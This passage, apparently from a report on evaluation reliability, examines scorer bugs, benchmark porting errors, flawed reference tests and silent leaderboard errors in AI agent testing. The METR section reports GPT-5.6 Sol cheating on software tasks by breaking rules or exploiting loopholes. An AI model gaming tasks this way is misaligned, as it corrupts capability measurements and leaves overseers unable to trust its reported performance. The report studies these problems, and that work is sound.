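The changelog doesn't give the size of Inspect's bugs, but researchers have measured similar faults in other software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how agent scaffolds affect models' scores on safety benchmarks. One part compared ready-made scaffolds, including CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, on multiple-choice questions about AI. Scores under those two differed by 48 percentage points, which looked like an important finding about scaffolds.

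Most of the difference came from a bug in the scorer, which took a capital letter standing on its own as the model's answer. When a model began with "I can determine that...", the scorer treated the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I, which didn't exist, and marked the answer wrong. Models in the OpenAI scaffold, which wrote 765 characters on average, often triggered the bug, while those in CrewAI typically replied with a single letter and didn't. The bug caused errors of 32 to 41 points. A correction that accepted only valid letters reduced the difference between the scaffolds from 48 points to 15. Gringras attributes the remaining difference to response format as well.

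The study's main scorer didn't have this bug because it checked that a letter was a valid option. Gringras wrote the faulty scorer later, under more time pressure. Running both on the same answers would have exposed the problem, even though one person was responsible for both. Instead, reading the raw answers exposed it. The study also repeated its statistical analysis under many different assumptions, which did not reveal the bug. Similarly, two testers who share a scorer can vary everything else about an analysis and still start from the same misread answers.

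Reasonable choices can have large effects too. If a response contains several statements of the form "Answer: (A)", a scorer can take the first or the last. Gringras took the last, because Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tended to reason at length before settling on an answer. On a benchmark of social bias, this raised Llama 4's score from 76.7% to 93.0% but made little difference to the other five models. A tester who had seen only those five would have had no reason to notice that taking the first answer was a poor choice.

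The study also contains a real example of the denominator problem. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scorer couldn't read 1.0% of the multiple-choice answers when the model worked without a scaffold, and 3.4% when it worked in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct lowers Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are excluded. These effects are small, but the treatment of unreadable answers determines whether the scaffold appears to make the model more or less safe. Gringras recommends reporting both figures, which seems right, since doing so takes almost no extra work once the answers exist.

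These results show that a one-line mistake in a scorer can change scores by more than the effect a study was designed to measure. They come from one author's software and a few benchmarks, so we can't use them to estimate how large Inspect's errors were.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The most dramatic example is from June 2026, when METR (2026) used its suite of software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run continuously. The suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

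The model cheated, in the sense that it broke the rules of a task or exploited a loophole, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR then had to decide what to do with those attempts. R&D World reports the results of three treatments:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours.
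- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the suite is reliable.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The model, tasks and attempts were the same, and only the scoring of the cheating changed. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

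Discarding the doubtful attempts, which is roughly what Inspect does when a grader fails, removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Those tasks provide much of the information about how long a task a strong model can complete. The remaining data constrain the 71-hour estimate so weakly that it means very little on its own: the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

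When a model cheats, we don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. If it could have, counting the attempt as a failure makes the 11.3-hour figure too low, and underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. Counting the attempt as a success avoids this but gives the model credit for a task it may have been unable to do. If METR caught all the cheating, an honest run would probably have produced a figure between 11.3 and 270 hours, which is too wide a range to be much use.

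Inspect's scoring policy has no category for cheating, so whoever writes the scorer or analyses the results has to decide how to score it. Two testers who had both followed METR's usual rule and published only the main result would have agreed on about 11 hours, without showing how that figure changes under other rules. METR published the alternative results too. A single tester who reports results under several rules can reveal more than two testers who agree because they chose the same rule.

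### One fix for everyone, and the results that stay wrong

However, a shared bug needs only one fix. Once somebody noticed that Inspect marked answer letters as wrong when they were in bold, the maintainers corrected the code and every user could install the correction. If twenty organisations had each written their own multiple-choice scorer, several would probably have made the same mistake. Each would have had to discover it separately, and some never would have. Gringras's scorer shows that people working alone also write bad patterns for finding letters.

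Sharing has also improved the records. Since version 0.3.261 (30 August 2026), Inspect has been able to store a standard reason with a score, such as a badly formatted response or a failed grader. UK AISI has since extended this to more of the built-in scorers. A tester who finds that a fifth of a model's wrong answers are labelled "invalid format" has a reason to read some of them. It would be hard to get many separate tools to adopt the same labels.

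But a correction only applies to later runs and to old ones that somebody rescores from the saved logs. UK AISI warned in the notes for version 0.3.259 that rescoring existing logs might change both the metrics and the number of attempts that count. I don't know of any evidence that testers routinely rescore published results. A figure in an old report stays as it was, and people continue to compare new models with it.

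Correcting a scorer can create false progress. Suppose a model often writes its answers in bold, and two organisations tested it in August with the uncorrected scorer and published the same low score. A newer model with the same habit and the same ability would score higher in October, only because the scorer had been corrected. The August baseline would seem reliable because both organisations had reported it. If they had used separate tools, at least one of them might have got the right score.

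Testers also update Inspect at different times. It had 35 releases between 8 August and 31 October 2026, about three a week, and an organisation in the middle of a long series of tests has good reasons not to change its software every few days. So two organisations that both use Inspect may well have different bugs. This accidentally gives them a little of the variety that separate tools would provide, but it could just as easily produce a disagreement that neither can explain. They can avoid some unexplained disagreements by publishing the version, the scorer, and the number of errors and unscored attempts with each result.

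## Shared task suites and the errors inside them

A wrong reference answer in a benchmark affects every framework that runs the benchmark. A company that uses its own software and a safety institute that uses Inspect will both mark correct solutions as failures. But if someone makes a mistake while rewriting the benchmark for Inspect, the mistake affects only the people who use that port. A tester with separate software could discover the porting mistake by comparing scores, but not the wrong reference answer, because the scores would agree.

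### How benchmarks get into Inspect Evals

Most tests in Inspect Evals began as benchmarks that other people had created. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers recruited volunteers to port them. The volunteers worked in five-week cohorts, with one technical project manager for every five to ten engineers. Each port started with a Benchmark Development Plan, which set out the test's scope, method and scoring, and how the volunteer would verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed this plan before anyone wrote code.

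Volunteers then paired up and checked each other's ports on part of the data. Automated tests ran on every submission, and reviewers read logs to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the problems. The logs can reveal a broken tool that makes every model look weak, or a model that passes by cheating.

Finally, the volunteers ran a leading model on the port and compared its score with the original implementation's. Any difference of more than 5% had to be investigated. Such differences were fairly common, because benchmark authors often don't publish details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

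This comparison is weaker than it sounds because running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so volunteers often used a random subset, with a limit of $100 or 10–20% of the data. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, a model's published score is 60%, and a volunteer tests the port on 50 of them. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so even a perfect port would score within 5 points of the published result only a little more than half the time. A port with a bug that lowers the model's score by 5 points would still fall within that range a little over 40% of the time. The check can catch a badly broken port, but it can hardly distinguish a good one from a slightly faulty one. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

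The comparison also favors ports that reproduce the original exactly, mistakes included, because a port that corrects a wrong reference answer may not match the published score. This matters because the maintainers list buggy reference implementations among the main obstacles they met.

They also chose to compare models without special elicitation, because the best prompts and scaffolds differ between models and nobody can try them all. This makes sense for comparing models, but a tester who uses the same setup to measure a dangerous capability may underestimate it.

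The maintainers later added more requirements. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* asked contributors for a report on whether the test measured what its name claimed, and for an analysis of each model's transcripts, which could be limited to a random 100. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommended four precautions against faults of the kind that turn up in changelogs:

- fixing each dataset to a specific version, so that it can't change unnoticed
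- writing a "gold solver", which submits the reference solution to check that the scorer accepts it
- letting errors crash the run instead of hiding them
- having a capable model attempt the task, to confirm that the limits on time and messages are high enough.

The same document tells contributors to use Inspect's own components wherever possible, since "less code is better". Less new code probably means fewer porting errors. It also means more task suites depend on the same built-in scorers, so a bug in one scorer affects more suites.

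The maintainers no longer enforce these standards. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, they have stopped accepting code for new evaluations and keep the old rules as a template for people to review their own work. New tests go into the register instead. *About the Register* explains that these tests skip the former "lengthy QA process" and that the results of most remaining checks inform users without blocking a submission. Users can read those results and decide what to trust, which brings back some of the duplicated checking that Arcadia Impact wanted to eliminate. Anyone in a hurry may assume that a listed test has passed the old review.

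Approved contributors still repair existing ports. Once someone has reported a fault and uploaded the logs, as UK AISI's package notes request, a contributor can write a fix, add tests for it and try the evaluation on a few samples. A language model and a human maintainer then review the change. But an Inspect log can't show whether the original benchmark has the same fault, so someone has to read the original code or run a parity test to find out.

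### Three porting errors and their effects

Inspect Evals gives each test a version such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up whenever a change could make new results incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to run the test differently. Users can tell from a higher number that scores may have shifted, but not by how much or in which direction.

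The port of MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, changed version twice in a week. On 19 February 2026 the maintainers made it skip a competition about recognising whale calls, because the data was no longer available. On 26 February they raised the time limit for each attempt to six minutes. Skipping the competition could change a score on the full set by little more than one percentage point, but the longer time limit could matter more, especially for slow models. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses this example to warn that a newer model might score higher only because it had more time. The guide's scores are illustrative, so they don't measure the effect.

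The port of Google DeepMind's suite briefly allowed 50 guesses, another porting error that probably had little effect on scores. The error came from the settings of an Inspect agent, so someone who ran the same challenges in DeepMind's own software would not have encountered it.

A much larger and better measured error arose outside Inspect. In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline by looking up and changing database records, while a language model plays the customer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, ran 4,320 attempts at the shop tasks in a separately written framework. The attempts covered 30 tasks, four agents, six models playing the customer and two languages, with three runs of each combination.

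To grade an attempt, τ-bench's scorer does the following:

1. It takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database, carries out the reference solution and takes another fingerprint.
3. It compares the two fingerprints and returns a verdict.

The verdict is correct, but the scorer never restores the agent's version of the database. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's framework scored each attempt separately after the session had ended, when the database contained the reference solution. It therefore compared the reference solution with itself, so even an agent that changed nothing could pass the database check.

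Chen repaired the results by replaying every recorded tool call on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 tool outputs exactly, which is good evidence that it was accurate. Attempts that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

Correcting the error lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 percentage points and moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. Its original lead was too small to be reliable, but after the correction it was clearly behind the new leader, Qwen3.7-Plus.

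This case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Chen attributes the leftover database to the benchmark and the late second reading to the new framework, and the wrong scores required both. Separate software therefore helped cause the error, but it could also have exposed it. If someone had run the same agents in τ-bench's own software, a gap of nearly 30 points would have been hard to ignore. Inspect Evals' 5% rule would also have caught the error, provided a reference score existed for one of the agents.

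A gold solver would not have helped, because the reference solution is supposed to pass and did. An agent that does nothing is a better test here because it should fail. Chen recommends two other checks that take little effort: scoring the same finished attempt twice to see whether the verdict changes, and confirming that the database still holds what the agent left there.

Chen combined checks like these into a suite of eight and tested it by inserting faults into scorers. The suite detected 54 of 57 distinguishable cases. The three misses all involved the same fault, a scorer that hid its own errors, in three different settings. Chen wrote all the faults, so the detection rate may not hold for faults that nobody has thought of. An attempt to apply the suite to another benchmark failed because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from that benchmark's records.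 Testers can check a scorer this way only if its developers make that state available.

### Errors in SWE-bench and FrontierMath

In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or feature request from a real Python project and has to change the code in response. Automated tests then check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. The tests are part of the benchmark, so a test that rejects correct code will do so both in Inspect and in a developer's own framework, unless somebody edits the test.

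In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and explained why it would stop using the benchmark. The auditors examined the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs, not a random sample. They found that at least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share for the whole benchmark could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems in the same way. But o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are less likely to be too strict.

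OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes results on flawed tests harder to interpret. If a test requires a function name that isn't given in the problem, a capable model that works out its own solution will usually fail, while a model that has memorised the original solution can pass. Running the benchmark in a second framework wouldn't show which model had memorised the solution, because that model could pass there too.

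Some tests in SWE-bench Verified have the opposite fault and accept code that doesn't work. Yu and colleagues reported in 2025 that 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks had insufficient tests. A fair total should include both kinds of error, because they don't cancel out. A model can be marked wrong on some problems it solved and right on others it didn't, and still get a plausible overall score.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer programming tasks, isn't clearly more reliable than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. This isn't directly comparable to the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, which is the share of flawed problems among those OpenAI selected because o3 often failed them. As a share of the whole benchmark, the known rate of over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%, so SWE-bench Pro could be the worse of the two. This comparison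 is only rough, since the definitions of "broken" and "flawed" may also differ.

Errors are also common in tasks that don't require running code. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, counted across all difficulty tiers. An error can be in a problem's wording rather than its reference answer, so the share of wrong reference answers may be lower than 42%. But scores on the old and corrected versions measure different things, even if the same framework produced both.

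### Auditing benchmarks with a language model

Finding most of these errors requires someone to read the task, and expert readers are scarce. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of good practices for tests of AI agents. It covers task validity (whether success depends on the ability the task is meant to test), outcome validity (whether the score reflects what the agent achieved) and how authors report their benchmark. Experts applied the checklist by hand to a fixed set of benchmarks.

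Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave this work to AI agents. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark and arranges the instructions, files, reference solutions and tests for each task in a standard form. Another agent then reads each task and looks for three types of problem:

- Instructions may leave out something that the tests require.
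- The environment may lack something the task needs. For example, a prompt might tell the agent to inspect a project's history with Git, a version-control tool, when Git isn't installed.
- The scoring may reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

The auditing agent has to cite the file that supports each finding and rate how severe the issue is. A major issue makes the task unsolvable, while an expert could work around a minor one. In the main audit, the agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. It saw only the benchmark's files, not records of models attempting the tasks.

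The audit covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Developers had recently reported their leading models' results on some of these benchmarks, and others came from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The agent found a major issue in 8,819 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

The share of tasks with a major issue ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% of the 3,900 tasks in safety and alignment. Coding had the second-lowest share, at 14.1%. About half of the issues in safety tests concerned the scoring, which often relies on a grading model or a detailed marking guide. Shared safety tests may therefore need more checking than the better-known coding benchmarks.

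These percentages come from a language model's judgements. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for every flagged task, the share with a real major issue would be about 19% instead of 25.7%.

But the system also misses errors. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently proposed repairs, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 issues. The audit found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't included, and a manual review of seven of those tasks confirmed most of the findings. So the 25.7% figure could be too high or too low, but the errors are unlikely to be confined to a few carelessly made benchmarks.

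The system found more issues when it could also read transcripts and test results from earlier runs. On the benchmarks it audited both ways, the audit without transcripts found on average only 53% of the major issues that the audit with transcripts found. Some faults appear only when the software runs, which supports reading logs as well as code. The result also suggests that a second audit by the same model can help, provided the model has different evidence.

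Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of some models. Errors in these benchmarks seem to make models look weaker more often than stronger, which is the more dangerous error in a test of risky capabilities. Part of the increase could come from an auditor's bias toward blaming the task when it sees a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues argue that agents' failures don't explain the additional findings, and their reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25 sampled major findings on SWE-bench Verified.

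### How long the errors lasted and who found them

Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gema and colleagues, who rechecked the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, and found errors in 6.49% of them. By then, MMLU had been one of the most popular tests of language models for about four years.

| Error | Time before discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
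| 50 guesses in the port of DeepMind's suite | About ten days | Apparently the port's maintainers |
| Over-strict tests in SWE-bench Verified | About a year and a half | OpenAI, which had introduced the benchmark |
| Errors in FrontierMath | Up to about a year and a half | Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published the corrections |
| Database left changed by τ-bench's scorer | Up to about two years | Chen, while auditing the scorer |
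| Wrong or faulty questions in MMLU | About four years | Gema and colleagues, outside researchers |

The durations in the table are approximate, and some people probably noticed individual errors earlier. Even so, wide use doesn't seem to guarantee quick discovery. Thousands of people can run a benchmark without reading its questions, and most have no reason to read them if their scores resemble everyone else's.

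OpenAI was led to the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified by its own repeated runs of one model, which it could have done even if nobody else had used the benchmark. Until someone read the tests, every new tester reproduced the same false failures, and this made the failures look like a limit of the models.

The way people choose benchmarks can keep faulty tasks in use longer. Inspect Evals, like most testers, prefers tests that leading models still struggle with, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But a task that rejects correct solutions also looks difficult. As models improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures and help keep a benchmark in use that would otherwise be too easy.

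Outsiders can't check most FrontierMath problems because Epoch keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. Publishing the problems would have let more people find the errors, but it would also have increased the kind of contamination that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The number of people using τ-bench made little difference to whether the problem was found, because those who ran the benchmark in its own software got correct verdicts and had no reason to investigate. Their experience showed only that the scorer worked in that software, so it couldn't establish that the scorer was safe to use in another framework.

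After someone finds an error, the correction still has to reach each port. Inspect Evals advises pinning datasets to a specific version, which protects users from unexpected changes but also keeps out corrections until someone updates the port. Even then, users who need to compare a new model with an old one may deliberately stay on the old version, because otherwise they would have to rerun the old model on the corrected tasks. That can be expensive for long agent tests, and it is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

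## Four silent errors on public agent leaderboards

A shared framework can spare its users from each writing the same faulty code. This was one aim of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents run by a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) claimed that the team's shared software eliminated "common implementation bugs" and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. A year later, an outsider recomputed some of HAL's results and found three errors in them, along with further trouble on a second leaderboard, τ²-bench.

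### The two leaderboards and the audit

HAL combines an evaluation framework with a website of results. To test a scaffold, a developer connects it through one short function. HAL then starts the machines, logs the model calls, runs each benchmark's scorer and adds up the cost. For the 2025 paper, the team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. One benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks about booking, changing or cancelling flights.

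Kapoor and colleagues warned that evaluation software can fail silently. If an agent exceeds a provider's rate limit and doesn't report it, the framework records a wrong answer. They also used a language model to read logs and found a serious fault in a scaffold from τ-bench's official code. The worked examples it shows the model included tasks from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard the results. Any other tester who used the official scaffold would have had the same leak.

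τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench. It comes from the same company, Sierra, and has its own leaderboard and additional kinds of customer service, such as telecoms and banking.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited both leaderboards from their published records, without running an agent or calling a model. HAL encrypts its logs to keep the tasks out of training data but publishes the script that decrypts them. Liu decrypted the logs, recalculated the totals, and replayed the agents' recorded actions through the benchmarks' own software.

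### Successful attempts that HAL stored as failures

HAL ran nine models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to τ-bench, while the Generalist is supposed to work on many benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution looks up or changes something in the database, the Generalist's published accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling's. But the scorer had graded only 51% of the Generalist's attempts, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's, and HAL had stored the ungraded ones as failures. A reader who didn't know this could reasonably have concluded that a general-purpose agent is much worse at this job than a specialised one.

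The cause was how τ-bench decides that an attempt is over. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a scorer that runs when either the model playing the customer sends a stop marker or the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as one that transfers the customer to a human. If neither happens, the scorer does not grade the attempt.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow it to change. She booked less than 24 hours ago, though, so the agent can cancel the ticket, and she asks it to. Suppose that the reference solution requires this cancellation and nothing else. The recorded result can still depend on the scaffold:

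- With Tool-Calling, the agent cancels the ticket and tells her so. She has nothing more to ask, so the model playing her replies with the stop marker. The scorer compares the database with the reference solution and gives the agent a 1.
- With the Generalist, the agent cancels the ticket, sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer such a message with the stop marker, and there is no further turn in which the conversation could end. The scorer never runs, and HAL stores a 0.

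This 0 looks the same as the 0 given to an agent that cancelled the wrong flight. Inspect leaves an attempt out of the denominator when the scorer crashes, but a rule like that would not have helped here because nothing crashed.

Liu graded the missing attempts by replaying the agent's actions and applying τ-bench's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the 13-point gap. The table gives results for the nine models that HAL ran with both scaffolds.

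| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, fully graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

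Each row is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. But the size of the correction clearly varies, from 7 points for GPT-4.1 to 20 for o4-mini. The error therefore distorted comparisons between models as well as between scaffolds. Among the 27 runs with either scaffold, grading everything reverses 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings.

The tie is weaker evidence of the Generalist's skill than it may seem, because most of the 13 points came from tasks that only require the agent to look things up. τ-bench often passes an agent on these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it does nothing at all. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller gain is solid, though, because the agent made the required change in all 23 of the attempts that account for it.

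HAL's own page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known issues, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory rules. Liu's figures are what HAL should have published under τ-bench's rule, but they don't measure how well the agents would serve real customers.

Neither piece of software is easy to blame on its own. τ-bench's rule works for agents that wait for the customer's reply, and an agent naturally finishes with a closing message. The error arose when HAL combined the two. Two testers who both ran the Generalist in HAL would have agreed on 0.30. HAL's team did run another scaffold, and the results visibly disagreed, but this looked like a finding about scaffolds, as it did with Gringras's misread letters.

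### The scorer's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's environment keeps a list of every action that anyone carries out in it. To grade an attempt, the scorer resets the database and carries out the reference solution in the same environment, so the reference actions go on the same list. HAL saved this list as the actions the agent had taken. Liu compared it with the tool calls in the raw model logs and found the scorer's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records.

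The most misleading records are the 58 in which the agent never used a tool but the saved list contains the complete reference solution. Someone who read only the list would think the agent had worked through the task perfectly. A developer who trained a model on these records would be training it partly on reference solutions.

Deleting the end of each list doesn't always remove all of the scorer's actions. They usually come last, but when the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, HAL added the closing message after the scorer had run, which left the reference solution in the middle. Liu's first count missed 73 records for this reason, and Liu later posted a correction. Liu also replayed the lists with and without the scorer's actions. For tasks with at least two reference steps, the original lists reproduced the recorded score 70% of the time, and the cleaned lists 92% of the time.

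Chen's inflated retail scores also arose because τ-bench's scorer doesn't undo its changes. In Chen's case the changes remained in the database, while in HAL they remained in the action list, where they corrupted the records but didn't affect the scores. So two separately written frameworks inherited different errors from the same shared code, and comparing their scores wouldn't have led anyone directly to the common cause.

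### Costs that HAL counted twice

HAL publishes the cost of each run because a slightly more accurate agent can be many times more expensive. A scaffold often calls a model through a general-purpose library, which then calls the provider's own library. HAL's logging tool, Weave, can record both calls, one nested inside the other, even though the model replied only once. HAL added up every record. Liu examined 134 runs with logs and found that HAL's cost was exactly double the correct figure in 70 of them and correct in 46.

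Whether HAL doubles an agent's cost depends on the scaffold and the model's provider, so cost comparisons between agents are unreliable. Suppose one agent costs $40 and another $50. If HAL doubles only the first agent's cost, that agent appears at $80 and looks more expensive. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the costs for one scaffold were all correct, while most of those for the two others were about twice the true amount.

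HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but Liu's figure is $74.99. Both are believable prices for 50 airline tasks, so a reader had no reason to suspect the higher one. Kapoor and colleagues had removed redundant logging calls before analysing their transcripts, but HAL's cost calculation still included those calls.

Other software can make the same mistake. Braintrust, a company that sells logging tools, has a support note titled *PydanticAI integration counts wrapper spans as LLM calls*. It describes nested records that inflate the count of model calls in Braintrust's own product.

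A wrong price matters little for safety, but HAL's token counts had the same error. Evaluators often state the token budget behind a result to show how hard they tried to elicit a capability. A tester whose token counts were doubled could report giving a model 50 million tokens when it had used only 25 million.

### Old attempts under new scoring code

After a benchmark's maintainers correct its scorer, they can either rerun every agent, which is expensive, or regrade the saved attempts. Regrading a written answer requires only the text. To regrade an agent task, the software must first rebuild the environment and repeat the agent's actions, which can fail.

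τ²-bench includes a command for grading saved attempts again. Liu applied it to public files from several versions of the benchmark, with three quite different results.

In the banking tasks, the maintainers had corrected the scorer and warned that the new scores weren't comparable with the old ones. Liu found that the correction worked as they had described and that no attempt went from a pass to a fail. It still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among the 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The maintainers managed the correction well, but anyone who compared a new banking score with an old one would have been misled.

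A new release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, and its notes listed the changes with no such warning about comparability. When Liu regraded 800 old attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

The telecom tasks produced the most extreme failure. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an interactive mode of τ²-bench, in which the agent guides a customer through steps such as fixing a data connection, and a solo mode, in which the agent does everything itself. The grading command recognised solo mode by one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment for interactive mode and left out the customer's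 tools.

When it then repeated the agent's actions, every call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command printed a warning for each call, carried on without the changes those calls should have made, and then printed a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the recognised agent name kept its original score, which is good evidence that the name check was the cause.

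The warnings might have alerted someone watching the screen, but they don't appear in the score. Software that runs the command and keeps only the score would record an apparent collapse in the agent's ability.

Testers outside the official leaderboard also use τ²-bench. Inspect Evals has a port of the banking tasks, which by default gives the agent a simpler way to search the bank's documents than the official leaderboard does. A difference between a score from the port and one on the leaderboard could therefore come from the model, the search tool or the version of the scorer, and a reader couldn't tell which from the two scores alone.

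### Corrections beside unchanged numbers

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October one of HAL's maintainers replied that the team had reproduced all three in its own archive. By then the team had added notices to the website. One says that some costs are too high, by amounts that vary between rows. Another says that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and that readers shouldn't compare them directly with Tool-Calling's. A third tells people who use the records to remove the reference actions, including those in the middle.

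The team responded in five weeks, which is quick for a project whose code it had already archived in July, but the notices did not change the numbers. In early November the team had not recalculated the costs, and the project's home page, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, lists its top airline scores and prices without any correction. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's correction to the name check had not yet been accepted.

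HAL has published a corrected score beside an automatic one before. Its home page lists Claude Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold at 77.8% on CORE-Bench, followed by "95.5% manual", the score after people corrected the grading. This suggests that about 18 points of the rise from 42% to 95% in Anthropic's CORE-Bench example came from the grading. The HAL team could add a similar column to the airline results without running any agents, because Liu has released the scripts.

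Liu could find these errors only because HAL had published its code, saved attempts and raw model logs along with its scores. A closed leaderboard with the same errors would probably still have them. But publishing this material does not ensure that anyone will check it. The HAL paper appeared in October 2025, and nobody reported these errors until September 2026. Anyone who reran the published code in the meantime would have reproduced the errors, and might have taken the matching numbers as confirmation that the scores were correct.

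HAL's team had looked for errors more carefully than most. But its automated log review covered only scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks, so it did not include the Generalist's airline attempts. Finding the missing grades also required a different kind of check: recalculating the scores from the underlying records and investigating why they differed.

### How much the audit can establish

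*Silent Instrument Errors* is a single-author preprint about two leaderboards. The HAL findings are well supported because the maintainers reproduced them. The τ²-bench findings lack that confirmation, although Liu's method reproduced the official banking score of 24.74% for Claude Opus 4.5 when applied to the version that produced that score.

The offline grading of the Generalist is slightly less certain. When Liu tested the replay method on attempts that HAL had already graded, it matched the recorded score for 97% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the mismatches were attempts that HAL had marked as passes and the replay marked as failures, so the fully graded accuracy of 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high.

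These are also academic leaderboards. No one decides whether to release a model based on how it handles flight changes, and Liu notes that none of the errors alters which generation of models is stronger. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many agent benchmarks also wait for a formal ending before scoring, keep layered logs, and use scorers that replay solutions. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a survey, so we can't use it to estimate how many safety tests have such errors.

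If one did, the ungraded attempts would be the most worrying. An agent that broke into a test network and then exited in an unexpected way could get the same score of 0 as one that never broke in.

### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes several inexpensive checks, none of which requires a second framework:

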